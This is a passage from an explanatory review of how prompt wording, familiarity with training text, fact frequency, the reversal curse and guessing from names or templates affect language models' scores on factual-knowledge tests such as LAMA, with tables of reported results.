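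Scoring errors like those Hua and colleagues found probably don't explain changes this large. With the standard wording, fewer than 1 percent of any model's responses failed to match a listed option. But one of the options was "I don't know", and some models chose it far more often than others. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose it so often that it scored 6.6 percent, below the 8.6 percent expected from random choice. If a concise instruction changes how often a model chooses "I don't know", its score will change even though its knowledge hasn't.

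### The most recent models

For the leading commercial models of 2025, paraphrasing the prompt changes average accuracy by between almost nothing and about six percentage points. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models in *Brittlebench*, using six multiple-choice tests with no solved examples in the prompt. They tried several versions of each kind of change and recorded the loss in accuracy from the most damaging one. The table shows the average loss in percentage points for four of the models.

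| Model | Paraphrases | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.6 |

Every model except GPT-5 lost far fewer points from paraphrases than from typos. The paraphrases may have been unusually easy because GPT-4o wrote them. Romanou and colleagues suggest that language models tend to make questions more standard when they reword them. Paraphrases written by people could lower scores more.

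GPT-5's reasoning setting may partly explain its loss of 5.7 points. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested GPT-5 with full reasoning on 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance exam, and the prompt made almost no difference. The model scored 98.8 percent with a bare question, 98.6 with detailed advice on method, and 98.6 when told to reply with a single letter. Claude Opus 4 stayed between 97.8 and 98.0. With scores this high, at most 2.6 percent of the questions could have switched between right and wrong from one GPT-5 prompt to another. But two small reasoning models that scored only around 60 percent also moved by less than two points, so high accuracy doesn't fully explain the stability. Ku changed the instructions but not the exam questions, and the exam tests reasoning about a given text more than memory for facts.

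Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's loss from typos and similar errors only from 2.8 points to 2.4. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tested models that judge progress on a task from images, found that reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrased instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive. Larger models in that study also tended to be more sensitive than smaller ones. Faghih and colleagues found that larger models tended to be less sensitive when they tested six sizes of Qwen 3 on text questions. Qin, Wang and colleagues found the same in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which compared 50 open models by how their internal handling of a prompt changed.

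Wording still affects what newer models write. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of alien creatures that models invent. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 with the standard prompt and 6.57 with a version that used "picture", "organism" and "a planet other than Earth". GPT-6 Astra's average ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 across six wordings. Each average comes from only ten responses, and an invented creature can't be right or wrong, so these results are weak evidence of how much wording would change the same models' scores on factual questions.

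## Why does it matter how closely a prompt matches the training text?

Training teaches a language model which words follow which contexts, so the model's ability to produce a fact depends partly on how the training text stated it. For a sentence of $L$ tokens, a text-continuing model learns by increasing

$$\log P(x_1,\ldots,x_L)=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

Suppose the training text contains "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu". The last term of the sum is the log probability of "Honolulu" after "The birth place of Barack Obama is", so training raises it directly. The sum has no term for the probability of "Honolulu" after "Barack Obama was born in". That probability rises only if the model handles the two contexts similarly enough that a parameter change that helps with one also helps with the other. This often happens, but it isn't guaranteed.

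"Close to the training text" can mean three things. The prompt may use wording that is common in that text, it may ask for a fact that the text mentions often, or it may ask for the fact in the direction the text stated it, for example from a person to a birthplace rather than the reverse. The difference matters for the lower-bound argument because a model may fail to produce a fact it has stored when the wording is unfamiliar, but it may never have stored a rare fact at all.

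### Familiar and unfamiliar wording

In *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022) claim that models inevitably do better with prompts that share the language patterns of their training text, which they call prompt preference bias. They tested BERT, GPT-2 and two other models on 32 of LAMA's relations, with at least five equivalent wordings for each. On the relation for which languages a person speaks, BERT-large scored 3.90 percent with one wording and 65.44 percent with another. Across all the relations, it averaged 23.45 percent with the worst wordings and 46.73 percent with the best. The ranking of the four models changed with the wording on 31 of the 32 relations.

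The name used for the subject also affects the answer. BERT-large completed "The capital of the U.S. is" with "Washington", but completed "The capital of America is" with "Chicago". The researchers collected up to five names for each subject. On average, a model gave the same answer under every name for fewer than 40 percent of the facts.

None of this proves that resemblance to the training text is the cause. Cao and colleagues argue for that explanation with a causal diagram, in which the habits of written language shape both the training text and the prompts, but they did not measure how closely each prompt resembled the text. They did change the text, by giving four models a little extra training on 99,000 sentences from web pages, from the Wikipedia passages that accompany LAMA's facts, or from a mixture of the two. The table gives the LAMA scores after training on only web pages and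 on only Wikipedia passages.

| Model | No extra training (%) | Web pages only (%) | Wikipedia passages only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 37.1 | 30.5 | 40.2 |
| BERT-large | 39.1 | 33.1 | 42.5 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 16.9 | 15.2 | 26.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 22.6 | 22.1 | 33.1 |

The Wikipedia passages helped GPT-2 most, probably because its original training text did not include Wikipedia and BERT's did. But these passages state the facts being tested, so the models may have learned new facts as well as a new style. It is also unclear why BERT's scores dropped after training on web pages. BERT may have forgotten some facts, or it may have kept them but become less used to encyclopedic sentences.

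### Perplexity as a measure of familiarity

Searching the training text for a prompt is usually a poor way to measure how familiar the prompt is. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, looked for 108 news-classification prompts in the training text of OPT, a family of models from Meta, and found only nine of them word for word. They turned to perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a piece of text. For a text of $t$ tokens, it is

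$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model gave the actual tokens a geometric average probability of one in ten. The researchers expected prompts with lower perplexity to work better, and tested this on nine tasks, with 94 to 178 prompts per task and no solved examples. The prompts differed in quality. On the news task, for example, the largest OPT model scored 40.9 percent with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2 percent with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?"

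The next table gives the correlation between a prompt's perplexity and its accuracy for the seven classification tasks. A negative number means the more familiar prompts did better, as the researchers expected.

| Task | OPT, 175 billion parameters | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions | −0.30 | −0.48 |
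| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Grammatical correctness | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |

Prompts with lower perplexity tend to get better results, but the strength of the relationship varies. Of the nine tasks, translating single words is perhaps the most like LAMA, since the model has to supply one specific word. On that task, the correlation between perplexity and the log probability of the right word was between −0.44 and −0.48 for OPT in all nine languages tested. Some of that correlation came from punctuation, because prompts with quotation marks around the words had both lower perplexity and better results. Among those prompts alone, the correlation was weaker, between −0.28 and −0.38.

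Familiarity can't fully explain which prompts work best, because OPT and BLOOM do best with different prompts even though much the same ones are familiar to both. For each classification task, Gonen and colleagues listed the ten prompts with the lowest perplexity for each model, and on average the two lists had 7.1 prompts in common. The lists of the ten most accurate prompts had only 3.1 in common.

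Perplexity is still a useful guide to picking a prompt when there is no labelled data. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, used it to choose templates for classifying Chinese texts. The template with the lowest perplexity beat a random choice in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset when the templates were hand-written, and in 11 of 16 when they were generated automatically. The paper's most striking example is less convincing than it looks, because its two templates differ in relevance as well as familiarity. A template meaning "[very/not] pleased" classified shopping reviews with 73.1 percent accuracy. The unfamiliar "[yellow/green] black", which has nothing to do with whether a customer liked a product, had an accuracy of 50.5 percent, about chance.

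A more recent experiment, *Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. and colleagues, 2026), compared how well models solve the same school mathematics problems in more common and rarer words. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the problems both ways, and the researchers kept the 738 pairs that three human annotators all judged to have the same meaning. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5 percent of the problems in more common words and 63.6 percent in rarer words. Llama-3.3-70B solved 88.8 and 80.5 percent. The researchers had no access to the models' training data, so they estimated how common the words were from public word counts. The problems also test comprehension and arithmetic more than memory, and a person might do worse on the rarer wording too.

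### Comparing prompts with the training text directly

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, studied LAMA's own facts and searched the text that BERT had learned from. For each fact, they compared a wording that occurs there word for word, with the answer filled in, to a wording that does not. For example, the text contains "Edmonton is the capital city of Alberta" but not "Alberta, which has the capital city Edmonton". (BERT gave the right answer to both.)

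On average, a verbatim match raised the chance of the model giving the matching answer by only 3.0 percentage points for BERT-base and 4.1 for BERT-large. The effect varied widely between relations, however. In 25 retrained versions of BERT, it was 42 points for religion and 31 for musical genre, but close to zero for several others. Jiang and colleagues' search for better templates had also produced its largest gain on religion.

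The researchers got these figures by comparing similar cases statistically, without retraining a model on altered text, so the figures depend on the assumption that no unmeasured factor influenced the results. Their definition of a match was also so strict that a single extra comma would break it. If the estimates are roughly right, BERT usually doesn't need to have seen the exact sentence. The benefit of familiar wording must then come mostly from looser resemblance, which perplexity is meant to measure.

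The best-controlled evidence on wording comes from models trained on the same content in different words. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on English web text and another on the same text after machine translation into Spanish and back. In principle, both training sets contained the same facts. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the first model scored 72.3 percent and the second 70.0. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, they scored 44.5 and 40.1.

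Both tests are multiple-choice, and the researchers first scored them by which answer had the highest probability. They then added several paraphrases of every answer, right and wrong, and counted only the most probable version of each. The gap on ARC-Easy shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1. The gap on HellaSwag went from 4.4 points in favour of the first model to 1.3 in favour of the second. Paraphrasing the answers should not have closed the gaps if missing facts had caused them, though translation may have lost some content.

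This result supports the lower-bound argument less than it first appears to. The second model seemed to know less only because the test's wording was less familiar to it, but the paraphrases closed the ARC-Easy gap mainly by lowering the first model's score, from 72.3 to 70.4. Janeiro and colleagues found that the first model's probabilities had risen more for the wrong answers than for the right ones, and concluded that it had previously benefited from awkwardly worded wrong answers. Unfamiliar wording can therefore raise a multiple-choice score as well as lower it. The models also saw five solved examples in each prompt, so the scores are not zero-shot, and the experiment varied the wording of the answers but not the questions.

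### Common and rare facts

Petroni and colleagues compared BERT-large's accuracy on LAMA with how often its training text mentioned each fact's subject and object. Accuracy rose with mentions of the object but not the subject. This is weak evidence about what the model has stored, since guessing common answers such as "Paris" could produce the same correlation.

A better count is the number of documents that mention the subject and the answer together. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used software to label the people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM's largest version correctly answered about 25 percent of the TriviaQA questions with around ten such documents, and more than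 55 percent of those with around 10,000. The models saw four solved examples, but the trends were similar with other numbers of examples.

The number of documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer only approximates how many contain the information needed to answer it. In a hand-checked sample of 300 such documents, 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent contained some of it. But counting mentions of the subject or the answer separately works less well. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy was no longer related to either separate count.

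The researchers checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. They looked at how well people had answered questions from another test, Natural Questions, with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and found that people did best on the facts that were rarest in the training text. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions, which removed about 30 percent of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, because the first model had done badly on them too.

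The retrained model failed because its training text no longer contained the facts. No rewording could bring them out. A rare fact may be missing from an ordinary model for much the same reason, if a few mentions were not enough for the model to store it. Low accuracy on rare facts is therefore no evidence that models know more than they show. The size of the model matters as well. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM's largest version was over four times as accurate as its smallest, which had 560 million parameters, so even a very common fact may not find its way into a small model. (Tests of frontier models suggest that they have stored many obscure facts that they fail to recall, but showing this takes more than a low score.)

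Frequency also affects what we can conclude from a right answer. Elazar and colleagues estimated that BERT-base is 18.5 points more likely to give an object as its answer if that object is the one most often found in the same sentence as the subject. In RoBERTa, a similar model that they retrained on BERT's text, the effect was only 5.8 points. They included templates for which the usual object was likely to be wrong. One of BERT's completions was "Paris is not the capital of France". A model that has only linked Paris with France will still get the ordinary capital question right.

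### Asking for a fact in reverse

A language model can recall some facts in one direction but not the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this by teaching GPT-3 about invented celebrities. For 30 of them, every training sentence put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and for another 30, every sentence put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. They then asked the model new questions in both directions and counted exact matches.

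| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same order (%) | Question in the reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

(The figure of 50 percent is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.)

When the question presented the information in the reverse order from the training sentences, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from those sentences. It therefore had no preference for the correct name that a better wording could strengthen, whereas in the DirectX example the right answer was already BERT's second choice.

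The researchers tried models of several sizes from two families, enlarged the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples and added other facts stated in both orders, but the failure persisted. The models can, however, reverse a statement that appears in the prompt. For example, GPT-4 easily infers that B is A when the prompt includes "A is B".

Berglund and colleagues also found signs of the problem in facts that GPT-4 had picked up from ordinary training. When they asked it to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it succeeded 79 percent of the time. They then asked it to name the child in each of the resulting 1,573 parent-child pairs. It did so in only 33 percent of cases, even though the researchers asked each question ten times and accepted a single right answer. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Training to refuse questions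 about private individuals might have affected GPT-4's answers, but Llama models without any refusal training had the same weakness. The researchers treated this result as tentative because they did not know what GPT-4's training text contained.

The sum at the start of this section explains the failure, as does *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026). Training a text-continuing model on "A is B" trains it to predict B from a context that contains A. Answering the reverse question requires predicting A from a context that contains B, which the model never had to do when training on that sentence.

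As expected, models trained in other ways give different results. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learned by filling in blanks, scored about 80 percent on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. A different method of fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues write that the problem persists even after training on trillions of words, because a few facts are very common and most are rare. They greatly improved results on reversed questions by having models read every text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but names left intact.

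Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little evidence that these remedies unlock a fact the model already had. They compared two kinds of blank-filling training on four sets of reversal questions. Models succeeded only when training had explicitly made them predict the entity that answers the reverse question. Measurements inside the models suggested that they stored each fact as two separate entries, one for each direction.

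Whether the reversal curse makes a zero-shot score too low therefore depends on what counts as one fact. A model that has seen only "Florence was the birthplace of Dante" may complete that sentence but fail on LAMA's "Dante was born in ____". If Dante's birthplace counts as a single fact, the model knows it and the LAMA score is too low. But if the model stores each direction separately, its failure correctly shows that it lacks the direction LAMA tests.

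### Facts that a model has seen in only one form

A model can memorize a text completely and still be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people so that no questions about them could have leaked into the training text from the internet. Each person's six-sentence biography gave their birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. One begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

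The researchers trained small models from scratch on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half. The fine-tuning teaches a model what the questions mean without showing it any of the test answers.

When each person had only one biography, with the six sentences always in the same order, the models memorized the text but could hardly answer any questions about the other half of the people, with accuracy sometimes as low as zero. Larger models, longer training and different fine-tuning methods did not fix this. Accuracy rose greatly when the training text described each person in several ways, for example with different sentence patterns, a random sentence order, or the full name in place of "she".

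To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li looked at where the models stored the information. After varied training, they could read a person's details almost entirely from the model's internal state at the person's name. After training on a single fixed biography, the details were spread over the other words of the text. The biography's fifth sentence, for instance, gives the employer as Meta Platforms but refers to the person only as "she". A model can learn to predict the employer from the previous four sentences without linking the employer to the name. A question that contains only the name then gives the model too little information to answer.

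The timing of the questions matters too. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the original training instead of adding them later, the models correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half, even with one biography each. With more natural biographies written by Llama, they correctly answered 77.7 percent. Varied biographies of some people also improved the answers about people who had only one. This is encouraging for models trained on real text, where famous people appear in many forms and obscure people in few.

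The main result has held in larger tests. The same researchers report similar results in a follow-up with 20 million invented people, and another group confirmed the findings with a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion parameters. But even with varied biographies, models like BERT could not learn to answer the questions unless the answer was a single word or a set of independent words, such as a day, a month and a year.

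These results are compatible with the reversal experiments, in which 30 paraphrases of each fact made no difference, because those paraphrases all kept the name and the description in the same order. Varied paraphrases seem to help a model answer new wordings of a question in the direction it was trained on, but not in the opposite direction. Berglund and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li found the reversal failure independently, in models they had trained from scratch.

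The biographies are the clearest case of a model that stores information a fair question fails to bring out, as the lower-bound argument requires. They also show a limit to raising scores by moving the prompt closer to the training text. If a prompt repeated the first four sentences of a biography, the model would probably name the right employer and score higher, but it would still be unable to answer someone who simply asked where Anya Briar Forger worked.

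## Can a model answer correctly without knowing the fact?

Allen-Zhu and Li's models memorized facts but could not answer questions about them. Conversely, a model can answer correctly without having stored the fact if the answer is a common one or can be guessed from the subject's name or the template. This is the main objection to treating a zero-shot score as a lower bound.

### Common answers

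Some of LAMA's answers are far more common than others. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, point out that "jazz" is the answer to over 70 percent of the questions about musical genre. As a result, BERT-base's score of 31.1 percent on T-REx is only nine points above the majority baseline of 22.0 percent.

The stricter measure that Jiang and colleagues used, which gives every distinct answer equal weight, is called macro-averaging. Let $O_r$ be the set of distinct answers for relation $r$, $n_o$ the number of facts with answer $o$, and $c_o$ the number of those facts that the model gets right. The score is then

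$$\text{macro}(r) = \frac{1}{|O_r|}\sum_{o \in O_r} \frac{c_o}{n_o}$$

Suppose a test asks for the native languages of 100 people. Sixty speak French, and the other 40 are split evenly among 20 other languages. A model that always answers "French" gets 60 percent of the questions right. Its macro-average, the mean of its accuracy on each language, is 4.8 percent, because it scores 100 percent on French and zero on the other 20 languages.

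On T-REx, macro-averaging widens BERT-base's lead over the majority baseline to more than 20 points (22.8 percent against 2.2), so the model must be getting many of the less common answers right.

Macro-averaging doesn't rule out other kinds of guessing, though. A model that matches Italian-sounding names with Italian and Swedish-sounding names with Swedish would do well on both languages.

### Guessing from names

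Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, use an imaginary quiz to illustrate how a model can answer correctly without knowing the fact. A contestant says that the native language of the actor Jean Marais is French, which is right, and that the French actor Daniel Ceccaldi's is Italian, which is wrong. The contestant scores 50 percent but probably knew neither answer. BERT-base gave the same two answers. It also gave Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, who both spoke French.

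An Italian-sounding name can also suggest Rome as a birthplace. Elazar and colleagues note that this would be a sensible way to guess where Enrico Fermi was born if the training text did not mention it. But the facts they tested come from a database based on Wikipedia, which BERT was trained on. If BERT relies on the name to answer a question about one of these facts, it is not recalling the fact from its training text.

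To measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues made a harder version of LAMA called LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". They first deleted every question whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. This removed 12 percent of all questions and 81 percent of those about manufacturers. They then asked BERT to complete sentences like "Jean is a common name in the following language: ____". They deleted the original question if its right answer was among BERT's top three for either part of the person's name. This filter removed more than half of the questions about native language and nationality.

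The table gives average scores on Google-RE and T-REx combined. E-BERT-replace is a version of BERT-base that receives a vector learned from Wikipedia's text and links instead of the subject's name, so it cannot use the name's spelling.

| Model | All questions (%) | After the first filter (%) | LAMA-UHN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| BERT-large | 30.6 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
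| E-BERT-replace | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |

Much of BERT's drop seems to come from losing questions whose spelling hinted at the answer. BERT may have known some of the deleted facts, and the remaining ones may be more obscure, so its lower scores alone don't prove that it was guessing. But greater obscurity should also have hurt E-BERT-replace, whose score fell by less than a point. This comparison is imperfect because E-BERT-replace's vectors may contain facts that BERT never stored.

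Models with extra factual training show similar drops. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports that one such model, DKPLM, scored 32.0 percent on LAMA's T-REx questions and 22.9 percent on those that remain in LAMA-UHN.

### Negated and misleading questions

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) added words such as "not" to LAMA's questions. BERT-large completed "Birds can ____" with "fly" at a probability of about 61 percent, and "Birds cannot ____" with "fly" at about 74 percent. On T-REx's many-to-one relations, BERT-large gave the same top answer with and without the negation 45 percent of the time, and one version of ELMo did so 89 percent of the time.

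Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models mostly pick words that tend to occur with the subject, and ignore the negation. This is weak evidence that the original right answers were guesses, because a model that had stored the fact that birds can fly, but had never learned how "cannot" changes the meaning of a sentence, would give the same two answers. The researchers suspect that negated sentences are too rare in the training text for models to learn from.

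Their second experiment shows more about how secure the right answers were. They took questions that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a misleading word in front. When asked where Anatoly Alexine was born, BERT-large gave the correct answer, Moscow, a probability of about 30 percent. With "Kiev?" in front of the question, that probability fell to about 0.2 percent, and BERT-large answered Kiev.

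BERT-large lost 60 percent of its right answers on many-to-one relations, but only 30 percent on one-to-one relations, when the misleading word was a wrong answer it had already ranked highly. Guessing a common answer rarely works for one-to-one relations, so we expect more of those right answers to come from recall. The difference is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Templates that favour certain answers

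Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) make the most thorough case against LAMA scores in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*. They built a test, WIKI-UNI, from Wikidata facts for the same 41 relations as T-REx. Within each relation, every answer is correct for the same number of facts. BERT-large's precision was 30.36 percent on LAMA and 16.47 percent on WIKI-UNI.

BERT-large's choice of answers barely changed between the two tests, as the next table shows.

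| Average share per relation | LAMA (%) | WIKI-UNI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.0 | 7.8 |
| Questions on which BERT-large gave one of its five favourite answers | 57.9 | 52.2 |

The researchers then hid the subject as well, giving BERT-large queries such as "____ was born in ____" and recording the probabilities for the second blank. With no subject, these probabilities can come only from the template. In more than half of the relations, they correlated above 0.6 with the distribution of answers that BERT-large gave on WIKI-UNI when it could see the subjects. Cao and colleagues called this process "guided guessing", in which the template largely determines the answers and the subject has a moderate influence.

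That description probably goes too far. The correlations compare how often each answer comes up overall, so they don't show whether BERT-large used the subject to match people with cities. Its 16.47 percent on WIKI-UNI is almost ten times what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Elazar and colleagues estimated a smaller effect by a different method. BERT-base was 12.4 percentage points more likely to give an object as its answer if that object appeared most often with the template's wording in the training text.

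It is also unclear how much of the drop on WIKI-UNI reflects guessing. The WIKI-UNI facts come straight from Wikidata, whereas each T-REx fact comes with a Wikipedia sentence that states it, so BERT may have seen fewer of the WIKI-UNI facts in training. But if we use each test's majority baseline as the guessing rate, the guessing formula gives a retrieved share of about 11 percent on LAMA and 15 percent on WIKI-UNI, so fewer lucky guesses could explain the whole drop.

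### Why a better template may not retrieve more facts

Cao and colleagues also questioned the gains from searching for better templates. For each template, they hid the subject and compared the probabilities BERT-large gave to possible answers with the distribution of correct answers in LAMA. They measured the difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become less alike. Hand-written templates had an average divergence of 12.27 and a precision of 30.36 percent, while templates found by Jiang and colleagues had a divergence of 10.40 and a precision of 39.49 percent. Some individual templates differed much more.

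| Relation | Template | Precision (%) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work location | x used to work in y | 11.01 | 19.07 |
| Work location | x was born in y | 40.25 | 2.21 |
| Citizenship | x is y citizen | 0.00 | 24.67 |
| Citizenship | x returned to y | 43.58 | 6.32 |
| Instance of | x is a y | 30.15 | 22.98 |
| Instance of | x is a small y | 52.60 | 13.98 |

The prompt "x was born in y" is about birthplace rather than where a person worked, but it scored almost four times as high. The low divergence suggests that the prompt leads BERT to name cities that are common answers for work location. A higher score of this kind is not a tighter lower bound on what BERT knows about where people worked.

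The citizenship example is less damaging, because word form may explain it, as with the religion templates. "x is y citizen" calls for "Japanese", but LAMA's answer is "Japan". A template that calls for the name of a country will have a lower divergence and will also be a fairer question. Cao and colleagues' measure can't separate these two effects. (Zhong and colleagues checked for a related problem by searching for prompts on networks with no training.)

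### Adding examples or a passage

The same problem with answer types affects prompts that contain solved examples. Cao and colleagues put ten random examples of the relation before each question, none of which contained the answer to that question. Precision rose from 30.36 to 36.23 percent. For citizenship questions, precision rose by 43 points, while the share of answers that were countries rose by 84 points.

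The examples barely helped BERT-large choose between answers of the right type. When the researchers ranked the correct answer only against others of its type, its position improved for 33 percent of the questions, got worse for 31 percent and stayed the same for the rest.

Some of the gain still supports the lower-bound argument. If BERT-large already ranked the right country above all other countries, its answer was marked wrong under the original template only because a word that wasn't a country ranked higher. But BERT-large may have ranked that country first by guessing, in which case adding the examples would cause a lucky guess to be scored as correct.

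The researchers also added the first paragraph of a document that DrQA's search system had found for the question. Overall precision rose to 41.44 percent. It rose from 34.83 to 64.13 percent when the paragraph contained the answer, and fell from 25.37 to 23.26 percent when it did not. With the answer blanked out of the paragraphs, overall precision was 35.66 percent, mainly because BERT-large could often work out the missing word from the remaining text. A score with added text therefore measures reading as well as memory, and is weak evidence of what BERT had stored.

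### What remains after correcting for guesses

Guessing from names does not explain the benefit of better prompts. On the T-REx part of LAMA-UHN, which leaves out facts that are easy to guess from names, Jiang and colleagues' weighted combinations of prompts raised BERT-base's score from 21.3 to 29.4 percent and BERT-large's from 24.2 to 34.5. Part of that gain may come from fitting very common answers, because LAMA-UHN still has some and the researchers learned the weights from other facts of the same relations. On the macro-average for all of T-REx, which counts each distinct answer equally, the best combination gained 3.8 points for BERT-base and 5.0 for BERT-large. These smaller gains are better evidence that BERT had stored facts that a single hand-written template missed.

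Prompt bias can also hide a right answer. With the subject hidden, BERT-base completed "____ is affiliated with the ____ religion" with "Christian" at a probability of around 90 percent. It gave the same answer for Albanians, where LAMA's answer is "Muslim". Xu and colleagues removed the bias by subtraction. Just before BERT chooses a word, it represents the blank as a list of numbers, or vector. If $V_{T(x)}$ is that vector for template $T$ with subject $x$, and $V_{T(\cdot)}$ is the vector with the subject hidden, the corrected vector is

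$$\tilde{V}_{T(x)} = V_{T(x)} - V_{T(\cdot)}$$

With this correction, BERT-base answered "Muslim". It also changed its answer for the developer of iChat from Intel to Apple. BERT had named Intel as the developer of DirectX with the same template, "x is developed by y", so the same bias probably explains why Intel scored above Microsoft there.

The next table shows scores with hand-written templates before and after the correction. The uncorrected scores are higher than Cao and colleagues' because Xu and colleagues let the models choose only from answers of the right type.

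| Model | LAMA (%) | LAMA-UHN (%) | WIKI-UNI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 37.1 → 32.4 | 27.2 → 22.5 | 20.0 → 24.2 |
| BERT-large | 38.7 → 32.2 | 30.0 → 23.0 | 22.6 → 26.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.9 → 48.4 | 46.7 → 43.5 | 27.5 → 31.9 |

The correction lowered scores on the two tests with common answers and raised them on WIKI-UNI. Xu and colleagues read this as evidence that prompt bias had inflated the LAMA scores and stopped the models from using some of their knowledge. However, some of the gains on WIKI-UNI may come from better guessing rather than recall, because a model that stops favouring common answers will guess better on a test where no answer is common.

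If BERT-base had always given the answer each template makes most likely, regardless of the subject, it would have scored only 5.2 percent on LAMA. Prompt bias alone therefore can't account for most of its score with hand-written templates, although bias combined with hints from names could account for more.

### Guessing in later models

Later models guess too, although the most direct tests used fairly old or small ones. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that other researchers had used to study factual recall. For 510 of them, the template or the person's name could explain the right answer. This may be an overestimate, because Saynova's team counted the template as a possible explanation whenever the answer stayed among the model's top ten predictions after "he", "she" or "it" replaced the subject. They counted about 478 likely cases of recall.

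Saynova and colleagues also asked about people who do not exist, so the models had nothing to recall. Llama 2 7B completed "Ha Songmin, who has a citizenship of" with "South", presumably the start of "South Korea". For Wanda Hagel it gave Canada, which Saynova and colleagues attributed to the template. The researchers kept only answers that appeared in a model's top three for at least five wordings of the question. A guess can therefore survive rewording, so a stable answer does not prove that a model has stored the fact.

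Newer models are probably better at guessing from names. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) reports that language models predict nationality from a name much more accurately than earlier neural networks did. But in Xu and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B scored only about a tenth lower on LAMA-UHN, which leaves out facts that are easy to guess from names, than on LAMA. BERT-base scored about a quarter lower. Llama 2 may rely less on guessing because it has stored more facts, even if it can guess well.

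Larger commercial models also benefit from shortcuts on harder questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tested 41 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions that combine two facts, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They discarded a right answer if the model still gave it when "the person" replaced the name, much as Cao and colleagues had hidden the subject. They also avoided questions whose subject and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. Without these and other precautions, the models' average success rate was about three times as high. That difference can't be applied to single facts, because a model can know both facts and still fail to combine them.

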